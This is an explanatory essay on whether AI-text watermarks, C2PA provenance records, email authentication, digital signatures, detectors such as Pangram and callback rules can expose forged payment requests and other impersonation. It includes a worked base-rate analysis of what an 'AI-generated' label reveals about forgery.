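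The watermarks that distort a model's word choices least took far more training examples to learn. The learned watermark also faded when the model was trained further on ordinary text. This matters for persona steering because fine-tuning a model on a person's emails is that kind of training, so a developer making a harmless email assistant could weaken the watermark without meaning to.

TRACE might preserve more of such a mark. It only reweights the model's own probabilities, so a preference already in the weights would mostly carry through to the steered text. This follows from the formula, but Gu and colleagues did not test it. In any case, developers can't add a mark to copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

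European regulators considered a stricter approach in the first draft of the code, which proposed that open-weight models carry marks encoded during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger provisions on open-weight models in its comments on the second draft, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. Trained marks are so fragile that many would probably have failed in use under a strict rule, but the softer rule leaves open a gap that careful forgers are the most likely to use.

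### Signed files and signed messages

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a message since the sender signed it. The sender's program reduces the message to a short string of characters called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. It then uses a private key, known only to the sender, to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient's program checks the signature with a matching public key. If a thief changes the account number in a signed payment request, the check will fail.

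The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching signed records to files. A record can state which program made a file and how someone later edited it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how easily such records disappear, for example when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark in its images.

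The EU code requires signed metadata for most kinds of content, and IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. Free-form text is an exception because, as Freshfields explains, it can't carry metadata. Text pasted into an email loses any record attached to its source. An invoice sent as a file could keep its record, but that record might show only which program made the file. OpenAI notes that the signals in its own files don't identify who created the content, so a fraudster's invoice could have a valid record.

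The clerk would learn more from the manager's personal signature. Common email programs support such signatures, but a signature protects the clerk only if the office already has the manager's real public key and treats unsigned payment requests as suspect. A signature is also valid on a message that a chatbot drafted, which is the right result if the manager has approved the payment.

### A lookalike address, a hijacked account and a forged screenshot

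Email systems already run three automatic checks on a message's origin:

- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The recipient's server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending server signs the message with the domain's private key, and the recipient's server checks the signature with a published public key.
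- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The domain in the visible sender address must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes what should happen to messages that fail, such as sending them to the spam folder or refusing them.

Together these checks can block a message that falsely uses the company's exact domain. They don't examine the wording or identify the person at the keyboard. The table shows how they and the other tools would perform against three ways of faking the manager's approval.

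| Tool | Lookalike address | Hijacked account | Forged screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | No | No | No |
| Manager's personal signature | Yes, if the office requires one | Yes, if the thief doesn't have the key | Yes, if the office requires a signed original |
| C2PA record | No | No | Occasionally |
| Text watermark | No | No | No |
| Call to a known number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

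A fraudster who registers a domain with one letter changed owns that domain, so they can set up all three checks and pass them. The checks apply only to the domain, so a message can also pass with the manager's name in the sender field and an unrelated address behind it. Many phones show only the name. Microsoft found both a lookalike domain and executives' names in the sender field in the August campaign.

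A message sent from a hijacked account comes from the company's server, so it passes every automatic check. A personal signature would help only if the manager kept the private key somewhere the thief couldn't reach, such as on a separate physical device. If the email program signs everything automatically, a thief who controls the manager's computer can sign messages too.

The forged screenshot might show a chat in which the manager seems to approve the payment. Its C2PA record could show that an AI image generator made it, if the record survived. But a fraudster can type both sides of a chat and take a real screenshot of it. Genuine screenshots usually have no record, so a missing one doesn't indicate whether a screenshot is forged. The forged email thread in Microsoft's campaign also faked a conversation, but in text. DKIM can confirm that a server sent an email quoting a conversation,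 but not that the conversation took place.

A call works in all three cases because it doesn't rely on the message. The clerk has to call a number already on file, because a fraudster can put their own number in the email. Calling out is also safer than trusting an incoming call, because the caller's voice can be faked. Prosecutors allege that the men charged in New York used AI-generated voices of executives. A call would also have helped in some of the murder cases, because a killer with the victim's phone can send texts from it but can't easily answer a call from the victim's mother.

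The weakness of a call is that people skip it, especially under a deadline, and a junior clerk may not want to question the chief executive. With a fixed rule that every new account number requires a call, the clerk no longer has to decide whether to make one. The rule adds a few minutes per new supplier and works equally well against a steered model, a human forger and a recycled email.

### Detectors on Substack and in a prize dispute

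Publishers usually know who submitted a text and want to know how that person wrote it. On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added a button that lets readers scan a post with Pangram, one of the detectors in Epoch AI's test. Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* reports that the tool works on texts of more than 100 words and runs only when a reader asks. Writers can scan their drafts before publication, flag or remove results they think are wrong, and add a statement headed "How I make this".

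Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, announced the feature in a post titled "Against Claudefishing". He concedes that "not all AI writing is slop" (quoted in Gazetteer SF, *Substack adds AI detection tool to its platform*). He writes that the problem is a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get (passage quoted in McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*).

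By that standard, the writer's own statement is at least as important as the scan. A high score matters if the writer has promised human-written prose, but hardly matters if the writer has said that a chatbot drafts the text. Letting writers remove results protects them from false alarms, but it also lets writers who have misled readers remove correct results.

Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted by 404 Media, called detectors "notoriously, wildly inaccurate" and warned that one false accusation could ruin a reputation. Her description fits some detectors much better than others. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram gave every article an AI score of zero. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 per cent, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71 to 100 per cent. Ten articles from one organisation are too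 few to measure a low error rate, but enough to show that ZeroGPT and Sidekicker.ai are unsafe for judging anyone.

The Authors Guild was responding in part to a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers had found that Pangram rated one of the five winning stories, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, as 100 per cent AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation and the magazine *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and said detectors are imperfect. The foundation also said it was reviewing how it selects winners.

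Pangram's good record on human texts makes such a score worth investigating, but the score is not conclusive. It doesn't show how the author worked, and readers who scan many stories and publicise only the striking results will eventually find a false alarm. Drafts, notes and a conversation with the author would be better evidence. The Authors Guild advises publishers to disclose their methods, give authors a full chance to respond, and never cancel a contract because of a detector's result alone.

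Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told CJR (2026) that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". That is the right test for a reader who wants human prose, but it would not help if a stranger took over the reader's favourite newsletter, because the stranger may also be human.

### What an "AI-generated" label says about impersonation

Suppose 1 per cent of the payment requests in the manager's name are forgeries, fraudsters write 90 per cent of the forgeries with a chatbot, and a perfect detector labels every machine-written message. The table shows how likely a labelled request is to be forged, depending on how often the manager uses a chatbot to write genuine requests.

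| Manager's genuine requests written by a chatbot | How much the label multiplies the odds of forgery | Chance that a labelled request is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 48% |
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the clerk learns almost nothing from the label, and better detection can't help, because the manager and the fraudster use the same tool.

A watermark could even be mildly reassuring, because honest staff will mostly use commercial chatbots that mark their text, while careful fraudsters can use open-weight models that don't. If 60 per cent of genuine requests carried a mark and only 30 per cent of forgeries did, finding one would halve the odds of forgery. An office that treated marked emails as suspect would then be focusing on the ones less likely to be forged.

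Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude may mark an email that it has only proofread, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label. The point about publishers is right. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires businesses and other organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, but the European Commission explains that this duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty also doesn't cover a private email to a clerk. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the legal term "deepfake" doesn't cover text, so machine-written text isn't a deepfake under the law even when it imitates a real person.

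The first half is less convincing. Anthropic's support page lists proofreading among the uses that can leave a mark, but its longer explanation says a few corrections may be too few to detect, which agrees with the z of 0.7 calculated earlier. Translation is a better example. If a manager writes an email in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the email carries a full mark because Claude chooses every word, even though the manager decided everything it says.

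The strongest objection to this argument is that many people still don't use AI for their personal messages, and some have promised not to. For such a person, shown in the first row of the table, the label raises the chance of forgery from 1 per cent to nearly half. The label is also useful when a prize bans AI or a newsletter's writer has promised not to use it, because it can reveal a broken rule or promise even when nobody has been impersonated.

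Susser, a scholar quoted by KEYT, suggests using watermarks to estimate how much AI-generated text is in circulation. Such an estimate doesn't require classifying every message correctly, though it would miss text from models that don't add watermarks.

For a single message, the label is most useful when the recipient knows whether the supposed sender uses AI to write. If a grandmother has told her family that she types all her own messages, they would have good reason to phone her when a marked message in her name asks for money. The manager's clerk should phone about a new account number whether or not the email is marked.
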